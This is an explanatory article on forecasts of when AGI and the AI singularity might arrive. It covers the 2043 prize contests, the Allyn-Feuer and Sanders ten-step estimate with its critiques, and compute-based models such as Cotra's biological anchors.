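# The AI singularity: forecasts of when it could arrive and whether that could be before 2043

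## What is being forecast, and why the year 2043

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which improvement driven by artificial intelligence (AI) feeds on itself and leads to runaway growth. Most people who try to date it forecast something more definite that would probably come first, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some published dates fall within a few years and others near the end of the century. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about machines and economies, but much of it arises because forecasters use the same terms for different events.

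### Where the idea came from

People were extrapolating progress to a vertical line before computers existed. The American historian Henry Adams started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction and arrived at a general law of acceleration. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he later predicted that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him remarking that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

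The mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves open whether each improvement gets harder to find as the designers get smarter, a question central to much of the modern debate about growth.

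Good also offered dates. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that in 1962 Good guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the singularity famous. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he described it as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our old models of the world stop working. Based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said he could be wrong if single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. The hardware of the day might then fall short of the brain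 by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress would level off before anything "woke up".

The best-known date, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 computations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. That spending, a billion times $1,000, would add about 10^26 computations per second of capacity each year, which equals his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26 computations per second, so each year's spending would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

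AI Impacts objected that this calculation gives no reason to place the singularity at the billionfold mark rather than at parity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil explained in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that a billionfold multiplication is so profound a transformation "that we call it a singularity". That explains why he chose the label, but not why a break should come in 2045 in particular. The calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil argued separately that the software would be ready in time because understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially.

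### Events that can fall years apart

Even Kurzweil, the most famous optimist, has always given separate dates for AGI and the singularity. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he kept 2029 for AGI, which he described as a computer that can do anything a human can do. He also kept 2045, sixteen years later, for the singularity, by which he now meant people extending their brains into the cloud.

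AGI is defined by capability, and the test for it varies between forecasts. Transformative AGI must also meet a cost requirement, doing nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) point out that a superhuman but expensive system would not qualify, and neither would a cheap system with uneven abilities. For example, a machine that did a lawyer's work flawlessly but cost $10,000 an hour would replace few lawyers.

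Transformative AI is defined by its effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term for AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, without specifying a growth rate. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used it in her draft report on timelines for AI that makes the world economy grow by roughly 20–30% a year. A date based on Cotra's definition is therefore also a forecast of rapid economic growth, and it may not be comparable with a date based on the looser definition, which could refer only to the arrival of the technology.

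That boom is called explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as growth at ten times the rate typical of today's most advanced economies. The second threshold is somewhat lower because those economies grow more slowly than the world as a whole.

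Growth models use "singularity" more strictly, to mean that a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose an economy takes 28 years to double, then 14, then 7, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to 56 years, so the economy doubles infinitely many times within 56 years. An economy that doubles every 28 years also grows without limit, but it never becomes infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rules out literal infinity on physical grounds but allows that growth could speed up a great deal. A mathematical singularity is therefore best taken to mean that a model predicts strong acceleration, which something outside the model would eventually stop.

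An intelligence explosion is rapid improvement of AI by AI. It could happen inside a few research laboratories and leave the wider economy largely unchanged for some time. It could also come before AGI in the contest sense, if AI took over AI research before it could do jobs such as running a warehouse.

People have long confused what machines can do with their effect on the economy. Writers on AI often quote the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. As Muehlhauser noted, Simon added in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in some face-to-face services. Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, and he still expected people to be employed.

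### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists usually quote its growth after removing inflation. Small differences in the growth rate are easier to grasp as differences in doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. At an annual growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is 28 years at 2.5% and 2.6 years at 30%.

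World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and so has doubled every 20 to 30 years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios for the coming decades with a trend of 2.07%. The lowest adds 0.12 percentage points a year. Another reaches 18% growth after twenty years, and the highest, which follows the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reaches 30% in 2028. The table shows how much output would grow at a constant rate over sixteen years, roughly the time left until 2043.

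| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 16 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | 34 years | 1.4 |
| 2.19% | 32 years | 1.4 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.5 |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 14 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 67 |

The first two rows are nearly indistinguishable, so a forecast that gives AI's effect as a percentage of GDP can imply only a small change in growth. A 7% gain spread over ten years adds 0.68 of a percentage point to annual growth, which then returns to trend.

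Many economic forecasts instead use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If output grows by 2.5% and the combined amount of labour and capital grows by 1.5%, TFP growth accounts for the remaining percentage point. AI could raise output by acting as additional workers, or it could raise TFP by speeding up invention so that the same workers and machines produce more. A forecast of TFP growth is therefore a different number from a forecast of GDP growth, even when both describe the same future.

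Davidson's report also notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while the growth of world output has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth comes from which of these records people extrapolate. The shorter one suggests that steady growth will continue. The longer one makes another acceleration look much less strange, but it relies on economies very unlike the present one.

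### Two contests and a round number

The year 2043 entered the debate in September 2022, when the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for work that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, gave a 20% probability that AGI would arrive by January 1, 2043 and 60% that it would arrive by 2100. The year 2043 has no technical meaning, and Beckstead used the date interchangeably with "the next 20 years".

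The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimated probability of AGI by 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead described AGI by imagining a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program does it for $25 an hour or less. AI systems that changed the world as profoundly would also count, even if they could not do every job. After FTX went bankrupt, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

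In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called the contest the successor to the Future Fund's. The prize money was smaller, at $225,000 across six winning essays. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, or about the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. On the contest page, Open Philanthropy (2023) described AGI as something like AI that developers can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, for roughly what a person costs or less. It broadened the scope considerably in a footnote, which said that essays about "transformative AI" or "human-level AI" were also welcome.

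The judges were an anonymous panel of the funder's staff, and their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The Future Fund had set the same two figures as thresholds for paying half a million dollars. Although the judges worked for one organisation and had access to the same research, their estimates differed by as much as 35 percentage points. To earn that sum, an entrant would have had to lower Beckstead's 20% by 10 points or raise it by 25.

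Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that the contest drew 135 submissions. One of the two first prizes went to an essay on what interest rates imply about the date of AGI; the other winners wrote about risk. The entry by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which estimated under 1%, did not win a prize. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion they had rewarded, and he added in a comment below the announcement that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton". The panel's range is best read as a record of what some well-informed and interested people believed in early 2023, not as the output of a model.

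### How to read a forecast

Beckstead said his percentages were odds at which he would have been about equally willing to bet either way. A 20% probability of AGI by 2043 means that he would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrived by then. Nobody can check such a number against many repeated cases, and a single outcome, such as AGI arriving in 2040, would make 20% look low without showing it was wrong.

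Many forecasters instead give a median year, the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. A median of 2050 can still leave a substantial chance of AGI before 2043. For example, suppose someone at the end of 2026 gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2050, 24 years away, and assumes that the chance of it arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, is constant. The yearly chance p must satisfy (1 − p)^24 = 0.5, so p is about 2.8%. January 1, 2043 is 16 years away, so the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 0.5^(16/24), or about 37%.

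If the forecaster's probabilities instead form a bell curve centred on the end of 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance of arrival before 2043 falls to about 21%. A standard deviation of five years lowers it to about 5%, but few people could justify that much confidence about the timing of something nobody has built.

Beckstead gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and said that his probability per year was about twice as high at the start of the period as at the end of the century. Together, these put his median in the early 2080s, some forty years after 2043, even though he was directing hundreds of millions of dollars partly because AGI might arrive soon.

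Conditional forecasts need more care. Open Philanthropy's second contest question was about the probability of catastrophe after AGI, assuming AGI arrived by 2070, so an answer of 10% doesn't measure how likely AGI is. Median years can also depend on an unstated condition. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, and a median year of 2050 if it does. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is then 40%, and the unconditional median is later than 2050.

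Conditional probabilities are also the natural way to combine forecasts of AI capability and economic growth. Someone might put a 40% chance on transformative AGI by 2038 and, if it arrives by then, a 25% chance on growth above 30% a year before 2043. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by that route. Someone who doubts that AGI would raise growth that much could accept the 40% and still put the combined probability near zero.

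When AI will reach the capability and how fast the economy will change after that are therefore separate questions. To answer the first, forecasters multiply the probabilities of necessary steps, estimate the computing power required, extrapolate measured trends and survey experts. To answer the second, they rely mostly on growth models and on how slowly earlier technologies spread. Long-term interest rates bear on both questions, because investors who expected great wealth or catastrophe soon would have less reason to save.

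## The argument that transformative AGI by 2043 is under 1% likely

One way to forecast the arrival of a technology is to list everything that would have to happen first, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for transformative AGI, using a demanding definition, and arrived at a 0.4% chance by 2043. Both took AI seriously. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a physicist who had done well in forecasting tournaments, worked at OpenAI. They expected stunning progress over the following twenty years and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

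### The ten steps

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
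| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%. Those of the five derailment steps multiply to about 38%, so they lower the result much less. Readers can substitute their own estimates, and the next table shows how the result changes if some of the steps are assumed to be certain.

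| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots certain, or unnecessary | 0.7% |
| No derailments | 1.1% |
| Running cost certain | 2.5% |
| Running cost and fast learning certain | 6.2% |
| Running cost, fast learning and algorithms certain | 10% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

The contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. To reach 10% in this framework, a reader would have to treat algorithms, learning and cost as settled, or raise the geometric average of the ten probabilities from 58% to 79%. Reaching 45% would require an average of 92%.

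Some of the strictness comes from how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the question. The contest's definition required only that developers *can* train such AI. They took this to mean that the systems must already exist and be in use at scale, and their calculations assumed AI doing about 10% of the world's work, so their list includes mass production of robots and a huge expansion of chip factories. One critic pointed out that the contest's sponsor cared mainly about catastrophe, which an expensive superhuman system without a robot body might still cause. Dropping the cost and robot steps raises the estimate to about 4%, and dropping the chip step as well raises it to 9%.

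### Algorithms and fast learning

The 60% estimate for algorithms relies heavily on a record of slow progress at tasks that look easier than AGI. Researchers had a complete map of a small worm's 302 neurons, yet after a decade of work their simulated worm could not crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, the earliest made in 1940, and graded 27 as overoptimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later, radiologists were using such software as a tool, and advertisements for radiology jobs were increasing.

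These cases show that turning an impressive demonstration into a reliable product can take a long time, because unusual situations are so varied. They are weaker evidence about a date twenty years away. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves wrote that commercial self-driving within the decade would not surprise them.

Critics had trouble working out what the 60% was a probability of. Sanders explained that he and his co-author meant the chance that, by 2043, someone would have algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. The word "realistic" makes this hard to judge, because a poor algorithm with enormous computing power can often match a better one with less. There may therefore be no definite point at which the algorithms are good enough, and computing cost has its own step further down the list. One critic thought that the methods of 2023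 would probably produce AGI if someone could use 10^50 operations for training, a physically absurd amount. Sanders put the chance of that working at the first attempt at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent, a disagreement so wide that the two sides were hardly estimating the same event.

The same critics pointed out that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the delay in self-driving cars as evidence both that good algorithms were missing and that learning from the real world is slow. Their cost estimate also implied that the cars' computers were far too weak anyway. Any one of these problems could explain the delay, so if weak computers explain it, the delay is no longer much evidence for the other two.

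The second step, given a 40% probability, concerns how fast AGI can learn. People learn most skilled work through a long sequence of attempts, each informed by the last, and a specialist may need thirty years from birth to become competent. A machine that learned the same way would gain little from faster chips. An AI chef that must bake a soufflé, taste it and adjust the recipe cannot get through a hundred rounds much faster than a human chef. If AGI arrived in the late 2030s and needed decades to learn, it would not be ready by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that realistic simulations, a huge number of recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel and pooling what they learn might get round this problem, but they doubted that any of these would work quickly across the whole economy.

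Parallel learning was already standard practice, and the critics thought it deserved far more weight. One critic estimated that using ten thousand copies should cut the elapsed time at least tenfold, from thirty years to three or less. Developers can also copy a trained system as often as they like, whereas every human doctor has to go through medical school. Sanders accepted most of this but expected slow and expensive feedback from the real world to remain an obstacle. In running a company, for example, a chief executive has to build relationships with customers and employees over years. He said he was open to a higher figure, though his co-author was more pessimistic.

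The 40% looks too low on this evidence. It is the estimated chance of fast learning if algorithms as capable as a person's already exist, and in that case many people would be working on the remaining problem with very good tools. But doubling it to 80% would only raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.8%.

### How the cost step came to 16%

The lowest number in the chain combines a guess about how much computation AGI needs with a guess about how cheap computation will become.

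The first guess starts from the number of operations the brain performs each second. Cotra had estimated this at about 10^15, by assuming that each of the brain's roughly 10^15 connections between neurons fires about once a second and that each firing counts as one operation. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had used several methods and found a range from 10^15 to 10^21. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued for the top of that range. They added about three orders of magnitude to Cotra's estimate because a neuron is much more complicated than a single number in a program. In one experiment, researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron. They added another two orders of magnitude because a neuron can fire up to a hundred times a second and is also computing when it doesn't fire. Their resulting estimate was between 10^20 and 10^21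 operations a second.

The H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, did about 10^15 useful operations a second, and they assumed it would rent for $2.50 an hour in very large orders. Matching the brain's computation would therefore take between 100,000 and a million chips and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. To bring this under $25 an hour, with money left for training and a robot body, the cost had to fall by about five orders of magnitude.

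Better hardware could account for only part of that fall. Nvidia's chips had been improving by about 27% a year in computation per dollar, which compounds to a factor of about 38 over fifteen years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used fifteen years because they reserved the last five before 2043 for building the chips. They gave a 2% chance to no improvement, 50% to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold, 6% to a thousandfold and 2% to ten-thousandfold or more.

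The rest of the saving would have to come from an AGI that needs much less computation than they estimate the brain uses. They had little idea how much it would need, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation to a hundred thousand times as much. The next table shows which combinations fall below $25 an hour.

| Operations a second needed (each level 10% likely) | Hardware gain needed to get below $25 an hour | Chance of that gain or more | Contribution |
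|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or fewer | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | Out of reach | – | 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%, which they rounded to 16%. Almost two-thirds of it comes from the first row.

The result is sensitive to how coarse the levels are. Several combinations, such as 10^17 operations a second on hardware ten times better, cost exactly $25 an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted them as too expensive. Counting them as cheap enough would raise the step from 16% to about 25%. They had a reason to be strict, since the $25 was also meant to cover training and robots, but this choice changes the estimate more than many of the arguments about it do. The threshold is also generous, because about 90% of the world's workers earned less than $25 an hour and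 the typical worker earned closer to $1, so a system that only just met it would undercut few people.

Critics attacked the brain estimate hardest. Driving uses a good deal of human vision, prediction and planning. If it takes even 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that a human driver uses 10^18 to 10^19 operations a second, whereas one critic put the computers in self-driving cars at about 10^14. By that reasoning the cars should have been hopeless, but by 2023 they were carrying passengers around San Francisco. Sanders called this an excellent argument. He replied that the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar cities, crowded car parks and a firefighter waving them round a burning vehicle, and that this sort of flexibility might account for most of the brain's computation. He also said that he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat. Lowering it by one or two orders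 of magnitude would add 10 or 20 percentage points to the probability of that step and bring the final probability to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

Others started from the prices people were already paying. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote text for far less than a person on $25 an hour would charge for something similar. That comparison covers only tasks the model could already do, while the cost step is about a system that can do almost anything. Still, for tasks that machines have mastered, the brain has been a poor guide to cost, leading to estimates that were too high. A forecaster who expects this to continue should put much more than 10% on the first row of the table, which would raise the 16% by almost as many percentage points.

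### Robots

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI would need bodies because so much work is physical. They assumed a robot would last about 20,000 hours, like other heavily used machines. If $10 of the $25 an hour pays for the body, the robot can cost up to $200,000. That seemed achievable in 2023, when Boston Dynamics was selling Spot, its four-legged robot, for $75,000 and Tesla said its planned humanoid, Optimus, might sell for as little as $20,000.

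The paper's larger concern was the number of robots needed. If AI did a tenth of the world's work and four-fifths of that required a body, robots would have to work about 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasted 20,000 hours, factories would have to build 40 million a year just to replace those that wore out. By comparison, Tesla took thirteen years to get from its first sports car to making a million cars a year. The paper still estimated a 60% chance of achieving this step, because robotics was improving and AGI would presumably speed it up.

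The case for including robots on the list is less clear. A sufficiently capable AI could get by with clumsy bodies, or it could hire people to do the physical work. Sanders thought hiring people failed the definition, because nobody would say that machines had automated all work if everyone still had to go to their job. He also had good evidence that existing robot bodies were inadequate. Many people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, and they already have general intelligence, yet companies hardly used any such operators. If existing robots could do most physical jobs with a competent mind controlling them, somebody should already have been making money that way.

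The dispute matters less to the total than its length suggests, because removing the step altogether gives 0.7%.

### Regulation, war and other delays

Each of the last five steps gives the chance that a particular kind of event does not push transformative AGI past the deadline, in a world that would otherwise have met it. For war, this chance is 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay, which gives a 30% chance that war makes AGI miss the deadline. In their estimate, most of this risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all the leading AI chips. For depressions, they took a 10% chance over twenty years and halved it to 5%.

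The regulation figure has no such calculation behind it. They called it a guess and supported it with examples of technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of inherited genes. They expected pressure to regulate to grow as AGI got closer, people began to fear for their jobs, and governments saw what it meant for national security. A further 10% covered delay caused by AI, for instance if an expensive early AGI warned its makers to slow down.

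The effect of a pause depends on how close to 2043 transformative AGI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed that if it did arrive before 2043, it would more likely than not come in the last five years. If all the successful cases were spread evenly over those five years, a one-year pause would push a fifth of them past the deadline, and an eighteen-month pause would push 30%, the same as their allowance for regulation. A pause of a few weeks would make very little difference. If the successful cases were instead spread evenly over the last fifteen years, the eighteen-month pause would push only 10% past the deadline.

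The derailment steps therefore depend on the technical ones. Someone who raises the odds on algorithms and cost will usually also expect transformative AGI to arrive earlier, which leaves more time for setbacks before 2043, so the 38% should rise as well. Changing one number at a time, as in the second table, understates how quickly the final probability rises for someone who is more optimistic overall.

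Critics also found estimates that did not seem to account for the conditions they were supposed to assume. For example, if chip production had already expanded enormously, Taiwan would probably not be such a critical point of failure. Sanders called this a great criticism and acknowledged that the estimated risk from war might be too high.

A more damaging objection was that the list includes events that could derail progress toward AGI but none that could put it back on track. One critic proposed three: an international race for AGI, scientific breakthroughs from an early and expensive AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The original numbers imply a roughly 99% chance of missing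 the deadline, so including these events raises the final estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has only a 1% chance, the estimate is still about 3%.

The critic admitted that rescue might be harder than derailment, because a world off track could miss 2043 by decades. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had set aside no probability for these cases, and that including them was very reasonable and gives much higher numbers. This concession weakens the 0.4% estimate more than any dispute about a single step, because even a modest allowance for events outside the list would raise the estimate well above 0.4%.

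### Whether the steps should be multiplied

The probabilities of the steps can be multiplied even if the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Several readers complained that this dependence makes multiplying a mistake. As stated, the complaint is wrong, because multiplying fails only when someone uses a step's unconditional probability instead.

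The error can be very large over ten steps. Suppose each step has a 60% chance on its own. Multiplying the ten chances gives 0.6%. But if all the steps depend largely on the general pace of AI progress, success at the first suggests that progress is fast, and each of the other nine might have a 90% chance given success at the earlier ones. The product is then 23%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had adjusted for this danger. Their 46% for chips and power was well above what they would have given for the world in general. But the adjustment was incomplete. Their highest estimate of the chips needed to run an AI workforce assumes 10^18 operations a second for each worker, on hardware a hundred times better than in 2023. That combination costs exactly $25 an hour, which the cost step had already ruled out. A system cheap enough to pass the cost step cannot need that many chips to run, so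 only training requirements could justify the most pessimistic cases.

Critics also invoked what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing almost any event into enough stages makes it look improbable, partly because people overlook other ways it might happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their steps were generic and did not assume any particular kind of AI. They also repeatedly asked the critics to name the missing paths and give their own probabilities, but few did.

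One critic explained more clearly what could be wrong. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is one half, because a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Much of AI development seems to work like the sum. Efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips, and a capable AI can manage with a worse robot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this within the cost step, where an efficient algorithm can compensate for slow hardware, but they didn't let success at one step make up for failure at another.

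Sanders and his main critic eventually agreed that their biggest disagreement was over how much early AI would speed up the invention of better AI. Sanders expected a real speedup, but one limited by computing power and by the tasks AI still did badly. He accepted that if the speedup turned out to be much greater, his conditional probabilities would look too low and too independent of each other.

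### A higher estimate from the same contest

Another contest entry avoided the chain entirely and began from earlier forecasts. It converted four of them to 2043 and took a weighted average.

| Forecaster | Original forecast | Converted to 2043 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 52% by 2070 | 21.9% | 0.4 |
| Cotra | 50% by 2040 | 58.3% | 0.2 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10% by 2036 | 13.5% | 0.2 |
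| Davidson | 5.7% by 2036 | 8.2% | 0.2 |

The average is 24.8%. After adjustments for what AI could and could not yet do, the supply of cheap human labour and possible recessions, the entry's median estimate is 13.9%, with a range from 7.0% to 20.7%.

The conversion is crude because it assumes that probability rises in a straight line from the date of each forecast, and it extends three of the lines beyond the years that the forecasters had considered. It also contains an error, since the formula for Carlsmith gives 22.8%, which would make the baseline 25.1%. More seriously, all four forecasters worked at Open Philanthropy, which was running the contest, so their average is hardly an independent check on the judges. The entry's test for AGI was also easier to pass. Either lasting growth in world output of about 6% a year or a fall of 40% or more in employment in any large sector would have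 met it.

Giving some weight to even a crude alternative can raise an estimate as low as 0.4% considerably. Suppose a reader thinks that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are 90% likely to have framed the problem correctly, and otherwise falls back on an estimate of 13.9%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 13.9%, or about 1.7%. To stay below 1%, the reader would need to be at least about 96% confident in the framing, which is a lot of confidence to place in any ten-step model of a technology that does not yet exist.

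## Estimating a date from computing power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked what AGI would cost to run, while another group of forecasts starts from what it would cost to train. Training a modern AI system involves having it attempt a task an enormous number of times and making small adjustments to its internal numbers, called parameters, along the way. Researchers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. If a forecaster knew how many FLOP it takes to train transformative AI and how many a developer could afford in each future year, the forecast date would be the first year in which the developer could afford enough.

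Earlier forecasters compared computers' speed with the number of operations a brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the computation needed for training, and later models have kept her method.

Cotra first estimated a probability distribution for the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected the largest training run anyone could afford in each year by multiplying the money a developer would spend, the computation a dollar would buy, and the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. The product is called effective compute. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute, just as twice as many chips would.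 The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's effective compute.

### The biological anchors

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six answers, which she called biological anchors. The table follows the summary in *Grokking Bioanchors* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing.

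| Anchor | What it is based on | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
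| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Labelling a photograph takes about a second, whereas a research project can take months, so a million attempts at research projects take far more computing power than a million attempts at labelling photographs. But many long tasks can be broken into short ones. For example, a system that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step. According to Karnofsky, in *Forecasting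 transformative AI*, technical reviewers found the horizon the most contentious part of the analysis, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

To estimate how much computation would be affordable, Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Doubling every two years adds 0.15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, and doubling every 2.5 years adds 0.12, so the three trends together add about 0.39 a year, which is yearly growth of about 2.5 times.

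The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. A straight line between the first two figures gives about 33% before 2043. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the estimates were still in flux and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

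Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast earlier, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) noted the change in her median. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, found training on short tasks more promising, and seen faster progress than she expected.

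Her new figures imply slightly better than even odds by 2043. The probability rises by 15 percentage points in the four years to 2040 but only 10 in the following decade, and a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found that slowdown too steep. Some slowdown makes sense if a spending boom is driving progress, because the boom cannot keep its pace for decades. Once it slows, each year brings a smaller increase in computation and a smaller chance of crossing the threshold.

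### Letting AI do some of the work

In Cotra's 2020 model, the trends continue regardless of what AI can already do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) also accounts for AI speeding up the growth of effective compute by automating tasks in research and the wider economy.

Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. The 20% milestone would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, the 20% milestone would take 10^32 FLOP and full automation 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one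 to eight was plausible. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of about two orders.

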